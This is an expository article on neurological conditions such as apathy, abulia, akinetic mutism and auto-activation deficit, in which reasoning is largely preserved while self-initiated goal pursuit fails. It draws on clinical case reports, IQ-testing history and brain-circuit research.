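# Neurological cases where intelligence survives but goal pursuit collapses

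## Intelligence, motivation and the brain circuits that connect them

Damage to the frontal lobes, or to the deep structures that form circuits with them, can leave a person's knowledge, language and reasoning largely intact but end most of what the person used to do with them. Strokes, head injuries, tumors, surgery and degenerative diseases can all have this effect. Neurologists use different names for the resulting condition depending on its severity and which part of behavior fails. These cases also bear on the old question in psychology of whether the ability to solve problems and the tendency to pursue goals are one capacity or several.

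The following case is a composite of many clinical descriptions. A man of fifty-five sits by a window from breakfast onward. He gives the date correctly, explains a proverb, subtracts sevens from a hundred and discusses last year's election sensibly. When the questions stop, he does nothing more. His lunch has gone cold beside him, and he says he had not thought of eating it. When told to pick up the fork, he picks it up and eats. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* (Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens, 2020) notes that families often report this failure to begin things as the hardest consequence of a brain injury to deal with.

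### The steps between wanting and doing

Suppose a man needs to renew his passport to visit his sister abroad. He has to want the visit and judge that it is worth the fee, the photographs and a morning in a queue. Then he has to start, by getting out of his chair and looking for the form. While he looks, the goal has to keep guiding his actions, or he will end up reading the old letters in the same drawer. He also has other errands that day, so he must reach the passport office before it closes and still get to the bank. Over a longer period, he has to choose between goals, such as whether to spend his savings on the flight or a new boiler, and years of such choices affect how well his life goes.

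A visitor who finds him still in the chair at noon cannot tell which of the early steps went wrong. He may not care about his sister, he may think going isn't worth the queue, or he may want to go, think it worthwhile, and still not get up. Clinicians do see the last of these. Palmisano and colleagues describe patients who talk readily about their plans, and often know what they want to do, but lack the drive to begin. Some act when another person prompts them, though they often need further cues to finish.

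*The anatomy of apathy* (Le Heron, Apps and Husain, 2018) divides goal pursuit into choosing whether to act, sustaining the action, and learning from the outcome whether it was worth the effort. Learning affects later choices, since a person who does not register that an effort was worthwhile has less reason to make the next one. The neurologists Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois, whose scheme Palmisano and colleagues summarize, sort patients by what has failed: the link between emotion and behavior, the ability to work out a plan, or the ability to activate thoughts and actions without outside guidance.

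### Apathy and how it differs from depression

Clinicians usually call a lasting reduction in goal pursuit apathy. The American psychiatrist Robert Marin gave the word its modern medical sense in the early 1990s, when he defined apathy as a lack of motivation that does not result from a lowered level of consciousness, intellectual impairment or emotional distress. The lack is relative to the person's own past, so someone who was always idle does not qualify. Levy and Dubois later proposed defining apathy as a reduction in the number of self-generated, purposeful acts, which an observer can count without having to infer motives.

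Marin's exclusion of intellectual impairment, read strictly, makes it true by definition that apathetic patients keep their intelligence. In practice, the term is used more loosely. Le Heron and colleagues, for example, report apathy in up to 70% of cases of Alzheimer's disease, which destroys memory and reasoning. When a case report describes a patient as apathetic, therefore, only testing can establish whether the patient's intellect was intact. Most current use fits a definition of apathy as a lasting reduction in goal-directed behavior, thought and emotion that low consciousness, paralysis or sadness does not explain. Abulia and akinetic mutism are more severe. In abulia, a patient who is awake and able to move shows a marked lack of spontaneous action and speech, and in akinetic mutism the patient hardly moves or speaks at all.

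Depression can look much like apathy. Both reduce interest, energy and activity, and questionnaires for one pick up signs of the other. They differ mainly in what the person feels. A depressed person is typically sad, guilty or hopeless and suffers from the inactivity, while a person with apathy alone tends to report little distress about it and no bleak thoughts that would explain it. A patient can have both, which complicates research. Le Heron and colleagues note that some brain-imaging studies of apathy left out patients with depression, while others tried to correct for it statistically.

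### What an IQ score measures

Claims that intelligence has survived a brain injury have usually rested on an IQ score. Anderson (2017), in *Binet’s Error*, describes how psychologists build such a test. They collect questions that call for knowledge or reasoning, establish how hard each one is from the proportion of people who get it right, and keep those on which success goes along with success on the others. A person's score is then the number of correct answers, set against a norm. For children the norm was originally age. The German psychologist Wilhelm Stern divided the age at which a given score is average ("mental age") by the child's real age and multiplied by 100. That ratio breaks down for adults, whose mental age stops rising somewhere between 14 and 18, so modern tests compare each adult with a reference sample of the same age:

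IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − sample mean) / sample standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. On this scale, about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115, and about 2% score above 130.

Studies of brain-injured patients gave some of the first clear evidence that a single intelligence score can hide large differences between abilities. In the late 1930s, the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb tested people in Montreal whom the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield had operated on for epilepsy. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, describes R.M., a 30-year-old man who had lost his right temporal lobe at 22. R.M. scored 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on language tests but below the mean on mazes, block designs and other nonverbal tasks. Hebb remarked that R.M.'s manner and conversation might easily have convinced an interviewer that nothing was wrong.

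Hebb concluded from such patients that adult test performance reflects both present intellectual power and the lasting products of power exercised earlier in life. In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell published a version of this idea under the names still used today, fluid and crystallized intelligence. Cattell described fluid intelligence as a general ability to perceive relations between things, new or old, which grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized intelligence, in his account, consists of habits of judgment that fluid ability once built up in a particular field and that no longer need fresh insight. Vocabulary tests draw mainly on crystallized intelligence, while Raven's matrices, in which the person must find the missing piece of an abstract pattern, draw mainly on fluid intelligence.

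Given this distinction, a normal IQ score after frontal damage may hide a real loss of problem-solving, because adults can answer many test questions from stored knowledge. Shallice and Cipolotti, in *Prefrontal cortex and neurological impairments of active thought*, report that frontal lesions typically do impair performance on matrices and similar tests. The psychologist John Duncan has used the difference between these tests and tests of stored knowledge to explain preserved IQ. *Cognitive reserve and cognitive performance of patients with focal frontal lesions* (2017) likewise found lower fluid intelligence in frontal patients than in healthy people, after adjusting for age, education and estimated earlier IQ. The study excluded 78 patients, 60 of them because they could not cope with the tests, and most of those 60 had very large frontal lesions. Published averages may therefore reflect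 milder cases.

### K.M. and the riddle of the frontal lobes

Much of the modern puzzle goes back to another of Penfield's patients. K.M. fractured his skull at 16, damaging both frontal lobes, and afterward developed severe epilepsy. He became violent and stubborn. Loring and Meador (2006), in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*, add that he would set out to mail a letter and forget to do it. When K.M. was 27, Penfield removed about a third of the mass of his frontal lobes, from both sides. His Stanford-Binet IQ rose from 83 before the operation to 94 two months after it. His score on a second, largely nonverbal test rose from 63 to 75 according to Brown, or to 71 according to Loring and Meador.

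Hebb and Penfield concluded that available intelligence tests could not show what the frontal lobes do. They suggested looking at initiative and at the ability to plan and organize one's affairs, where they believed an impairment "must exist".

K.M. is weak evidence for that belief. Loring and Meador point out that he took different forms of the Stanford-Binet before and after surgery, that the later form had no vocabulary section, and that practice probably helped him on the second test. More importantly, the tissue Penfield removed was already scarred and was causing seizures, so the comparison is between a brain with a damaged, disruptive region and the same brain without it. After the surgery, K.M.'s temper improved, he served in the army until a seizure ended his service, and he found work easily, though a wartime labor shortage may have helped. His case shows that a man can lose a great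 deal of frontal tissue without a drop in IQ, but not that intelligence can survive while goal pursuit collapses.

Studies of wounded soldiers allowed a better comparison, because armies had tested the men while they were healthy. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber studied wounded American veterans for years and published a chapter called "The riddle of frontal lobe function in man" in 1964. Bigler (2009), in *Hans-Lukas Teuber and ‘The Riddle of Frontal Lobe Function in Man’*, traces the chapter to a symposium held two years earlier. Teuber (1972), in *Unity and Diversity of Frontal Lobe Functions*, reported on 121 men with head wounds, most of whom had pre-injury scores on the Army General Classification Test, a paper test weighted toward vocabulary and arithmetic. Years after the injury, scores had fallen little among men with frontal wounds but substantially among those with wounds farther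 back on the left, even after Teuber excluded anyone with lasting language trouble.

Yet Teuber also saw frontal patients who had become apathetic and seemingly slothful and who, in extreme cases, had "a curious inability in the initiation and termination of action". Frontal patients could also have startlingly good memories. One man with massive damage to both frontal lobes returned to the laboratory after five years, recognized a table, and recalled that the penny had been under the left-hand cup on the last trial of a guessing game there. Teuber called ordinary intelligence tests "especially unsuitable" for finding what such men had lost. However, the frontal group did badly on a test of finding line patterns hidden inside other patterns, as did every other group with brain wounds.

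### What the examiner supplies

The testing session partly explains how a patient can score well on an intelligence test yet fail to pursue goals in daily life. The examiner chooses the problem, implies that it is worth solving, tells the patient to begin, prevents interruptions from other tasks, moves on to the next item and says when time is up. The patient has to understand the problem and hold it in mind for a minute or two. The examiner does almost everything else that the man with the expired passport had to do for himself. A good score is therefore sound evidence that the patient can reason under those conditions, but it is little evidence that he would have started without being asked.

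Test designers knew that willingness affects scores. In a list that Brown reproduces, Cattell and colleagues included variation in the "strength and direction of volition and interest" among the sources of performance on an intelligence test. A skilled examiner who wants to measure ability reduces this interference by encouraging the person, but when a patient has lost initiative, the encouragement hides the symptom.

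Deficits do appear, however, on tasks that leave more to the patient. The psychologist Brenda Milner, who also worked with Penfield's patients, noticed that people with frontal operations said little spontaneously, although their knowledge of words was normal. She gave them a starting letter and asked them to write down as many words as they could within a time limit. Kolb (2022), in *Brenda Milner*, reports that patients with left frontal removals produced about 35 words and those with left temporal removals about 58, although both groups had a mean IQ of 115, one standard deviation above average. A botany professor with a superior verbal IQ wrote very few words, fell silent for some minutes and then said he could not think of any more.

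Milner's result doesn't establish a loss of drive. Patients with right frontal removals were normal at producing words, but did poorly when a later study asked them to invent abstract doodles. A general lack of motivation should have hurt both groups on both tasks. Milner's result does show that people with a high IQ can know words yet have trouble generating them unaided, which a test made up of specific questions would not reveal. In *Fifty Years of Prefrontal Cortex Research*, Burgess and Stuss (2017) still described clinicians as "desperately in need" of new ways to measure executive function, the control processes that plan, switch, inhibit and monitor behavior.

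### The loops between the frontal lobes and the deep brain

The brain's wiring helps explain why damage in quite different places can lead to similar inactivity. The prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, works together with the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain. Alexander, DeLong and Strick (1986), in *Parallel Organization of Functionally Segregated Circuits Linking Basal Ganglia and Cortex*, described this cooperation as a set of parallel loops. Signals leave an area of frontal cortex and enter the basal ganglia through the striatum, which includes the caudate and putamen. They then pass through output structures such as the globus pallidus to the thalamus, a relay near the center of the brain, and return to the frontal cortex. Two of the five loops in the original scheme serve movements of the body and the eyes, while the other three matter most for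 goals.

The lateral loop begins on the outer side of the prefrontal cortex and runs through the upper part of the caudate. Neurologists usually associate it with executive function, and damage makes people rigid and disorganized. The orbitofrontal loop begins on the underside of the frontal lobes, above the eyes, and is involved in valuing rewards and in emotional and social conduct. Patients with damage to it may become impulsive, irritable or oddly carefree. The cingulate loop begins in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface where the two hemispheres face each other, and enters the basal ganglia at the ventral striatum, their lower front part. It is usually associated with starting and sustaining effortful action. Loring and Meador observe that patients with damage at the cortical end of this loop move little and hardly speak on their own, yet those who can cooperate may do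 adequately on many neuropsychological tests.

If a loop works as a unit, damage to one part should have similar effects to damage to another. Teuber's review cites an early sign of this in monkeys, whose performance on a delayed memory task was disrupted almost as much by stimulating or destroying the caudate as by destroying the lateral frontal cortex. A small injury deep in the brain can therefore have effects similar to those of a much larger injury at the surface.

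Le Heron and colleagues consider a model of strictly closed loops too simple, because the circuits also connect with one another. Haber (2003) describes pathways in primates that could carry information from one functional circuit to another. Such connections make sense, because motivation has to reach the systems for planning and movement somehow. Symptoms do not match the circuits neatly either. Palmisano and colleagues cite a study in which patients with lateral prefrontal damage showed more apathy than those with medial damage, the reverse of what the usual assignments predict, although the patients with lateral damage could still feel and report negative emotions.

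Dopamine, a chemical messenger that midbrain cells release into the striatum and frontal cortex, adjusts how these loops respond to rewards. Raising dopamine makes rewards more motivating and increases willingness to exert effort for them, according to Le Heron and colleagues. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, and apathy is common at every stage of the illness.

The same review found that apathy was most consistently associated with changes in the anterior cingulate cortex and the ventral striatum, the two ends of the cingulate loop, across several diseases and brain imaging methods. The link is probabilistic. Among 100 consecutive patients with strokes in the territory of the artery that supplies the inner surface of the frontal lobes, 43% became apathetic. The risk was higher when the damage included the frontal pole, the cingulate region or the upper frontal cortex.

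## Failure to start actions in akinetic mutism and abulia

In 1941, the neurosurgeon Hugh Cairns and three colleagues named akinetic mutism, the most extreme loss of goal pursuit. Their patient was a fourteen-year-old girl with a cyst in the third ventricle, a fluid-filled chamber in the middle of the brain. She lay still and said nothing, though her eyes followed movement. When the surgeons drained the cyst, she began to move and speak again. Cairns suspected damage to nerve fibers beside the ventricle. *On the pathophysiology and treatment of akinetic mutism* (Arnts, van Erp and colleagues, 2020) reports that later researchers identified these as fibers that carry dopamine from the midbrain to the forebrain.

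Patients with akinetic mutism do not start eating or drinking and seem indifferent to pain, hunger and thirst. Some will obey a simple command or say a word or two. One woman, whose case the neurologist Antonio Damasio described, later said she had not talked because "nothing ever came to mind". Arnts and colleagues think her answer suggests that she had stopped thinking altogether, but she may have had thoughts that she did not remember.

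Abulia is milder than akinetic mutism. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher lectured in 1983 on what he called abulia minor. StatPearls (2024), a medical reference work, uses the same name for the condition of patients who join in what others begin but start nothing themselves. Its criteria for abulia are reduced spontaneous activity and speech, long delays before responding, and trouble persisting with a task.

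### Telling abulia from coma, paralysis and depression

A patient who lies still and says nothing may be unconscious or paralyzed, and doctors often misdiagnose the condition. *Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome after Traumatic Brain Injury* (Surdyke, Fernandez and colleagues, 2017) cites misdiagnosis rates as high as 43% for disorders of consciousness after head injury. A person in a coma does not wake, while a person in a vegetative state opens their eyes but shows no sign of awareness. In locked-in syndrome, damage to the pons, part of the brainstem, cuts the pathways from the brain to the muscles, so a fully conscious person can often move only their eyes.

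Surdyke and colleagues had to decide whether a 32-year-old woman who could not move or speak after a head injury had akinetic mutism or locked-in syndrome. An early scan showed bruising of the right frontal lobe, which made akinetic mutism plausible. However, she opened and closed her eyes on command without delay, and she eventually answered every question about herself and her situation correctly by moving her eyes. She did not pull away from pain, and she lacked the automatic balance reactions that survive in akinetic mutism. A patient with akinetic mutism who ignores commands may also still swat a fly. A later scan found a small injury in the pons, which supported locked-in syndrome.

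Doctors sometimes miss awareness during a bedside examination. *Case Report: Catatonic Stupor in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* describes a man whose doctors believed he was in a coma after a brain hemorrhage. Several days later, a junior doctor casually asked him to open his mouth and discovered that he was awake and aware of his surroundings. The bleeding had destroyed the nerves he needed to open his eyes. He answered with gestures when prompted, but had never tried to make contact, even to ask for help.

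*Unconsciousness or unresponsiveness in Akinetic Mutism?* describes a patient with large injuries to the inner surfaces of both frontal lobes. The patient did not respond at all, and their brain waves were compatible with a vegetative state. Doctors combined brain scans with other measurements, including the brain's electrical response to magnetic pulses, and concluded that the patient was conscious. The patient later began responding during rehabilitation.

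Depression is harder to separate from abulia in patients who can talk. In *Abulia following penetrating brain injury during endoscopic sinus surgery*, Grunsfeld and Login (2006) describe a 57-year-old woman whose surgeon accidentally entered her brain during a sinus operation, damaging her right caudate and nearby tissue. Before the operation she had worked full time with children who had learning disabilities and another 20 hours a week as a home health aide, but afterward she sat at home and did nothing.

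She scored as mildly to moderately depressed on a standard questionnaire, but most of the points came from loss of interest, energy and initiative. She scored low on sadness, guilt, worthlessness and hopelessness. Her examiners concluded that abulia was the main problem and that she was somewhat depressed about the person she had become.

### The telephone effect

Some patients who are silent with a visitor will answer a ringing telephone. Neurologists call this the telephone effect. *Telephone effect in akinetic mutism from traumatic brain injury* (Yarns and Quinn, 2013) reports it in a man with a head injury. A patient may say only "hello", but StatPearls describes people with abulia who talk on the telephone at length, fluently and animatedly. Doctors can test for milder abulia by telephoning a patient who will not talk face to face. Arnts and colleagues note that patients quickly lose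 the ability again when the stimulus ends.

A patient who answers the telephone clearly has working speech muscles and enough language to reply, but it is less clear how much reasoning the patient has kept. Arnts and colleagues treat the telephone effect as striking evidence that executive functions survive, yet they also suggest that the brain may be running on automatic pilot. If so, answering would need little executive control, since most adults have said "hello" into a telephone thousands of times. A long and sensible conversation is better evidence of reasoning because the patient has to understand new questions and compose answers, although the caller still starts the conversation and keeps it going.

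### Damage to the cingulate, supplementary motor area, caudate and thalamus

Neurologists most often link akinetic mutism to the anterior cingulate cortex. The most dramatic cases follow damage to both sides of the brain, while people with damage on one side usually recover gradually. *Postoperative Abulia Following Resection of Bilateral Anterior Cingulate Gyrus Glioblastoma* reports abulia after surgeons removed part of a tumor that had invaded the cingulate on both sides, although it had also spread into nearby areas.

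Damage to both anterior cingulates does not always cause akinetic mutism. Surgeons have made small cuts in both to treat psychiatric illness or pain, and have tied off the arteries that supply the region, which usually causes a stroke there. Arnts and colleagues cite reports that neither group of patients developed akinetic mutism, though other researchers found a milder loss of initiative after the cuts.

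One explanation is that the most severe cases also involve the supplementary motor area, a neighboring strip of cortex that helps start movement and speech. Arnts and colleagues note that damage to both the cingulate and its connections with this area leaves patients more immobile and silent than cingulate damage alone.

The evidence on deeper brain structures is just as mixed. In a review of 64 people with caudate damage, 18 had abulia, 15 of them with damage on only one side. But other authors found no loss of motivation after extensive damage to both caudates. Strokes near the middle of the thalamus can cause akinetic mutism, which becomes apparent once the patient's initial drowsiness lifts. Yet surgeons who destroyed parts of the thalamus on both sides to treat psychiatric disorders did not cause it.

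The site of the damage may also affect how alert the patient is. *Unique Presentation of Akinetic Mutism and Coexisting Thyroid Storm Relating to Stroke* (Kurukumbi, Dang and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes a drowsy form of akinetic mutism, which follows damage around the midbrain and thalamus, from a form that follows damage to the cingulate and adjacent frontal lobe.

Akinetic mutism can occur without permanent brain damage. *Reversible Akinetic Mutism after Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Haemorrhage* describes two people who developed it after an artery burst near the front of the brain. Scans showed no stroke damage to the cingulate, and both recovered rapidly. The report suggests that swelling, blood and excess fluid had pressed on the area and temporarily stopped it from working.

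### Temporary silence after brain surgery

Neurosurgeons often see a temporary failure to start actions after removing tissue from the inner, rear part of a frontal lobe. In this condition, called supplementary motor area syndrome, the patient wakes from surgery unable to speak and weak on the side of the body opposite the operation, even though the surgeon spared the primary motor cortex and its pathway to the spinal cord. Most patients improve, but at different speeds.

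Briggs, Allan and colleagues (2021), in *The Frontal Aslant Tract and Supplementary Motor Area Syndrome*, asked whether surgeons could prevent the syndrome by sparing the frontal aslant tract, a bundle of nerve fibers. The tract connects the supplementary motor area with regions farther out on the frontal lobe, including one important for speech. The study compared 23 tumor patients whose surgeon did not try to preserve the tract with 22 whose surgeon mapped it and cut around it. Temporary symptoms appeared in 11 of the first group and 2 of the second. Three patients in the first group and none in the second had permanent symptoms, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. In other studies, between 7% and 20% of cases were permanent.

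The location of the tumors also suggests that connections matter. Temporary symptoms were about as common among patients whose tumors affected only the tract (5 of 16) as among those with tumors in the supplementary motor area (8 of 29). But the surgeon adopted the new technique partway through the series, so patients weren't randomly assigned to the old or new technique. Avoiding the tract also meant avoiding some of the supplementary motor area.

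Abulia can last much longer after a stroke than after tumor surgery. *The circuitry of abulia* (Siegel et al., 2014) reports scans of a stroke patient whose deficits had not changed three years later. This may be because tumor surgery usually injures only one side of the brain, and people with one-sided cingulate damage also tend to recover.

### Mapping 28 lesions onto one network

In *Lesion Network Localization of Free Will*, Darby, Joutsa and colleagues (2018) tried to explain why damage in such different places leads to the same inactivity. They searched published case reports and found 28 people with akinetic mutism or abulia whose brain scans were clear enough to use. Nearly all had had strokes. The damage involved the globus pallidus in 29% of cases, the thalamus in 25%, the caudate in 18% and the brainstem in 11%. It involved the anterior cingulate in 21%, so most patients had no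 visible damage there.

The researchers used a technique called lesion network mapping, which identifies the regions that a damaged area would normally work with. It does not require new scans of the patients:

1. The researchers traced each lesion by hand from the published scan onto a standard map of the brain.
2. They turned to brain scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest. These scans track changes in blood oxygen, which roughly follow the activity of nerve cells. When the signals from two places rise and fall together, researchers call the places functionally connected.
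3. In each healthy brain, they correlated the signal from the place where the patient's lesion would be with the signal from every other point.
4. They combined the 1,000 results into one statistical score for each point and kept only the points with a score of at least 5 in either direction. This strict cutoff guards against chance findings when there are many thousands of points. The result was a yes-or-no map of the regions connected to that lesion.
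5. They laid the 28 maps on top of one another and counted how many lesions were connected to each point.

All 28 lesions were connected to the same part of the anterior cingulate. This overlap alone does not single out the cingulate, because all 28 were also connected to a larger area that included the basal ganglia, thalamus, midbrain and left anterior insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. That second overlap is less surprising, since many of the lesions were themselves in the basal ganglia or thalamus.

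A comparison with paralysis gives stronger evidence that the cingulate is involved. The researchers repeated the analysis with 25 lesions that had caused weakness on one side of the body. Those patients also fail to move the affected side, but they still want to. The lesions that caused akinetic mutism or abulia were significantly more connected to the cingulate, and to some other regions, than the lesions that caused weakness. Loss of movement alone therefore does not seem to explain the cingulate result.

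Darby and colleagues also studied 50 people with alien limb syndrome, in which a limb moves and the person denies moving it. Lesions involved the parietal lobes in 36% of cases, the inner frontal cortex in 24%, the corpus callosum (the bridge between the hemispheres) in 22% and the thalamus in 8%. Of the 50 lesions, 45 were connected to the precuneus, an area on the inner surface of the parietal lobe.

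The controls for this analysis were 39 lesions that had caused hemichorea, involuntary movements on one side of the body that patients still experience as their own. The alien limb lesions were more connected to the precuneus than the controls were. Darby and colleagues concluded that the drive to act and the sense of being responsible for an action depend on different networks.

They then checked this against earlier studies in which stimulating 16 places in the brain had altered people's sense of willing or controlling their actions. Fifteen of those places belonged to a common network that closely matched the volition and agency networks combined, and they were more connected to it than 17 places where stimulation had no such effect. A similar analysis of 13 imaging studies of catatonia, functional movement disorders and seizures without an epileptic cause gave an 85% match, but nobody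 had tested the method on that kind of data before.

The main result could mean that a distant lesion disrupts an undamaged cingulate, or that starting an action depends on the whole network. The study can't distinguish these explanations because the researchers inferred the connections from healthy people and did not measure activity in the patients. It also can't show whether a patient lacked the motivation to move, could not select a movement or could not begin one. Critics have questioned lesion network mapping itself.

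### The action-mode network and stimulation of the cingulate

Siegel and colleagues scanned the brain of a patient with abulia and found abnormal connections in the anterior cingulate and in two networks, one linked to memory and the other to executive function. Some researchers now call the second network the action-mode network because they think it prepares the brain to turn plans into movement. It includes part of the anterior cingulate, the supplementary motor area, and parts of the insula, putamen and thalamus.

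In *Action-mode subnetworks for decision-making, action control, and feedback*, Badke D'Andrea, Laumann and colleagues (2025) scanned 15 people for more than five hours each at rest, and for a similar time during tasks, and found that this network has four parts. To work out what each part does, they compared it with patterns of brain activity in published studies and identified the words most strongly associated with those patterns. One part matched words such as "conflict" and "decisions", another "movements", and a third "pain". They labeled these decision, action and feedback. The fourth matched no words, and they tentatively linked it to the sense of one's own body.

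The decision part was most closely connected to a separate network involved in reward and motivation, and the action part to regions that control movement. If these labels are right, damage to different parts of the network might cause different problems, such as failing to choose an action or failing to turn a decision into movement. The study did not test this in patients.

Electrical stimulation gives more direct evidence about what the cingulate can do. Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Motor and emotional behaviours elicited by electrical stimulation of the human cingulate cortex*, found responses at 32.3% of the cingulate sites they tested. Stimulation toward the front mostly produced emotions, bodily sensations and automatic responses such as changes in heart rate. Most of the complex movements came from stimulation farther back, in the anterior midcingulate. The lowest sites in that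 region produced an impulse to get up, higher sites produced hand actions in the space near the body, and the highest produced actions directed at the body.

In a smaller study, the neurologist Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated the same region in two patients, who reported expecting a challenge and feeling determined to overcome it. HealthDay's *Could Electrical Brain Stimulation Boost Perseverance?* reports that their heart rates also rose. Nothing similar happened when the researchers stimulated a point 5 millimeters away or only pretended to switch on the current. These results suggest that activity in the cingulate can create an urge to act, though pursuing a goal to the end takes much more than a brief urge.

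### How much intelligence survives

Nobody can measure the IQ of a person who neither speaks nor moves. Doctors sometimes try short screening tests of memory and thinking, but Arnts and colleagues consider these of limited value because patients cannot give the answers. A very low score could mean either that the patient could not work out the answers or that the patient did not respond.

Recovery does not show whether a patient could reason normally while ill, either. Cairns's patient spoke again, so the cyst had not destroyed her ability to speak, but she may not have been able to reason normally while it was pressing on her brain. The same is true of the two people who recovered after a burst artery.

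Many patients also seem to lose some intellectual ability. Six of Darby and colleagues' 28 cases come from two reports whose titles mention dementia or cognitive impairment. Strokes near the middle of the thalamus typically impair thinking as well as initiative. Drubach, Rabinstein and Molano (2011), in *Free Will, Freedom of Choice and Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration*, cite a survey in which specialists counted mental slowness, poor attention and distractibility as features of abulia itself. Slowness alone would lower a score on a timed test, even for someone who could eventually find the right answers.

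Grunsfeld and Login's patient completed a full set of tests 32 months after her injury. They showed executive dysfunction and mild disinhibition. She had trouble concentrating, and her family found her more forgetful. Yet she could describe how she had changed and explain that her low mood was a response to these changes. Her case is good evidence that self-understanding can survive a severe loss of initiative, but not that her intelligence was intact. Stronger evidence that intelligence can survive would have to come from people who do nothing when left alone but can complete a full intelligence test when asked, as some patients with auto-activation deficit can.

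## Loss of self-activation after small lesions deep in the brain

A person with auto-activation deficit may sit for hours without acting, speaking or, by their own account, thinking. If someone asks a question or suggests a task, the person responds, often competently, but stops soon after the prompting ends. Most known patients have damage on both sides of the brain, usually in the basal ganglia, and in some the lesions are tiny.

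Other names for the condition include psychic akinesia, loss of psychic self-activation and athymhormia. Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, traces the last name to the French psychiatrists Maurice Dide and Paul Guiraud, who coined it in 1922 from Greek words for mood and impulse. They used it for patients with what psychiatrists now call schizophrenia, and suspected that these patients had lost cells in structures deep in the brain, including the caudate and putamen. Sixty years later, French neurologists began to report people who had lost their drive after strokes or poisonings damaged the same structures.

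### Patients who act when someone prompts them

The first modern case was a healthy young man who developed a brain disorder after a wasp sting in 1968. *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis* (1981) describes his "mental vacuum" and his constant compulsive activity without anxiety or doubt. Dominique Laplane, the neurologist whose Paris group reported the case, soon added a second patient, who had survived carbon monoxide poisoning.

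In 1984, Laplane and colleagues described three people who had largely recovered from toxic brain damage but still lacked initiative. They had mild movement problems or none, and their intellectual abilities were normal. They did nothing when left alone, but became active when someone prompted them. CT scans showed damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, mainly in the globus pallidus. Laplane proposed that these patients had lost a system the brain uses to activate itself, which is separate from the abilities it activates.

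In the same year, a group in Marseille led by Ali-Chérif reported three more people with damage to the globus pallidus, all from carbon monoxide poisoning. The youngest was a 19-year-old woman. One morning her parents left her on a bench in the square of their village in Corsica to rest a little before going home. They found her still there after sunset. Another time she lay down under an umbrella on a beach and didn't move when the shade did, and her parents later found her badly sunburned.

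The beach story is more telling than the bench story. A person might stay on a bench because of a misunderstanding, but hot sun is uncomfortable, and she needed to move only a few feet to escape it. Ali-Chérif and colleagues also observed that their patients' actions tended to stop unless someone kept them going. But once a prompt was strong enough to start an action, the patients performed it correctly. Habib notes that prompting sometimes fails, so the contrast between spontaneous and prompted action is not perfect.

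### The professor and the police officer

In 1988, Habib and Michel Poncet, also in Marseille, described two men whose damage was smaller and easier to locate. Both had lacunes (very small strokes) in the head of the caudate on each side.

One was a 60-year-old university professor, widely respected in his field, who used to start work at three in the morning and loved gardening, reading and fine cooking. Within a few weeks he lost interest in all of it. "I do things just because I ought to," he said, and he ate only on principle. Habib followed him for more than seven years and saw no change. During that time he still taught occasionally, as a routine, and attended board meetings but never spoke first. He never began the conversation in the consulting room either, sitting silent and motionless until the neurologist asked something. His answers were brief and usually very appropriate.

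The professor kept some ability to act on what he knew he should do, which the young woman on the beach seems to have lacked. His remaining activities also came with external prompts, since a university schedules lectures and board meetings, and students are waiting in the room.

The other man, a 64-year-old retired police officer, became inactive over two or three weeks. He never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any, and he seemed to enjoy dishes he had once disliked as much as his favorites. His limbs were somewhat stiff and he walked a little like a person with Parkinson's disease, so difficulty moving may explain part of his inactivity, but it cannot explain his indifference to what he ate.

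Radiologists read the officer's CT scan as normal for his age, and only an MRI revealed the strokes. Doctors who saw similar patients before MRI was available could easily have suspected a psychiatric illness, and many might still do so. In a survey of British neurologists and psychiatrists that Habib cites, fewer than half thought disorders of drive were distinct from depression, and only 52% thought such disorders could indicate damage to the basal ganglia.

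Damage to these structures usually has other effects. In *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* (1994), Bhatia and Marsden found abulia in only 10% of people with lesions of the lentiform nucleus (the putamen and globus pallidus). Even caudate lesions usually did not cause it. Involuntary muscle contractions were far more common in the lentiform group, at 49%. The patients in Paris and Marseille are therefore a selected group, whom neurologists reported because their cases were striking.

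### An empty mind without sadness

When Habib asked the professor what he had been thinking about during a long silence, the professor always answered that he had been thinking of nothing. The police officer said the same. Neurologists call this mental emptiness, and some regard it as the core of the condition. However, *Sleep and dream mentations in auto-activation deficit* (Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues, 2013) attributes it to only some patients.

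Like Damasio's patient with akinetic mutism, these people may have had thoughts they did not remember. That explanation fits the professor badly, because his memory tested normal. He might still have had faint or fleeting thoughts that did not seem worth mentioning.

Leu-Semenescu and colleagues studied 13 people with auto-activation deficit during REM sleep, the stage when vivid dreams are most common. Live Science reported that even people whose minds are blank by day can dream at night. If so, their brains can still produce experiences without prompting from another person, at least during sleep.

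Compulsions also suggest that patients can still start some mental acts by themselves. One of Laplane's first two patients felt an "absolute necessity" to keep counting until he reached a multiple of nine, though nobody had told him to count. Two of the three patients from 1984 had repetitive habits that resembled compulsions, and some later patients had very elaborate ones. Habib considers compulsions inessential to the diagnosis because many patients have none. Patients may have lost only the kind of thought that leads to further thought or action, such as a plan, a worry or a wish.

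Sadness is mostly absent too. The professor never seemed bored or anxious, and neither of Habib's patients reported low mood. Habib contrasts their empty minds with the constant brooding of depression. Baars (2002) describes people with the condition as "frozen in an eternal calm". Because they do not suffer from their inactivity, they have one less reason to end it and rarely ask for treatment.

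### How intact the intellect is

Habib reports that the professor's tests showed a high level of intellectual functioning, normal concentration, normal ability to copy and construct shapes, and "strictly intact" memory. The exception was the Wisconsin card-sorting test, in which the patient matches each card to one of four samples. The matching rule may be color, shape or the number of symbols, but the examiner says only whether each match is right. After a run of correct matches, the examiner changes the rule without warning.

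The professor had not found the first rule after 50 cards, although a person who tests each of the three obvious rules in turn should find it within a few. The police officer was moderately impaired on the same test and on the Stroop test, in which a person names the ink color of a word that spells a different color. His other results were normal.

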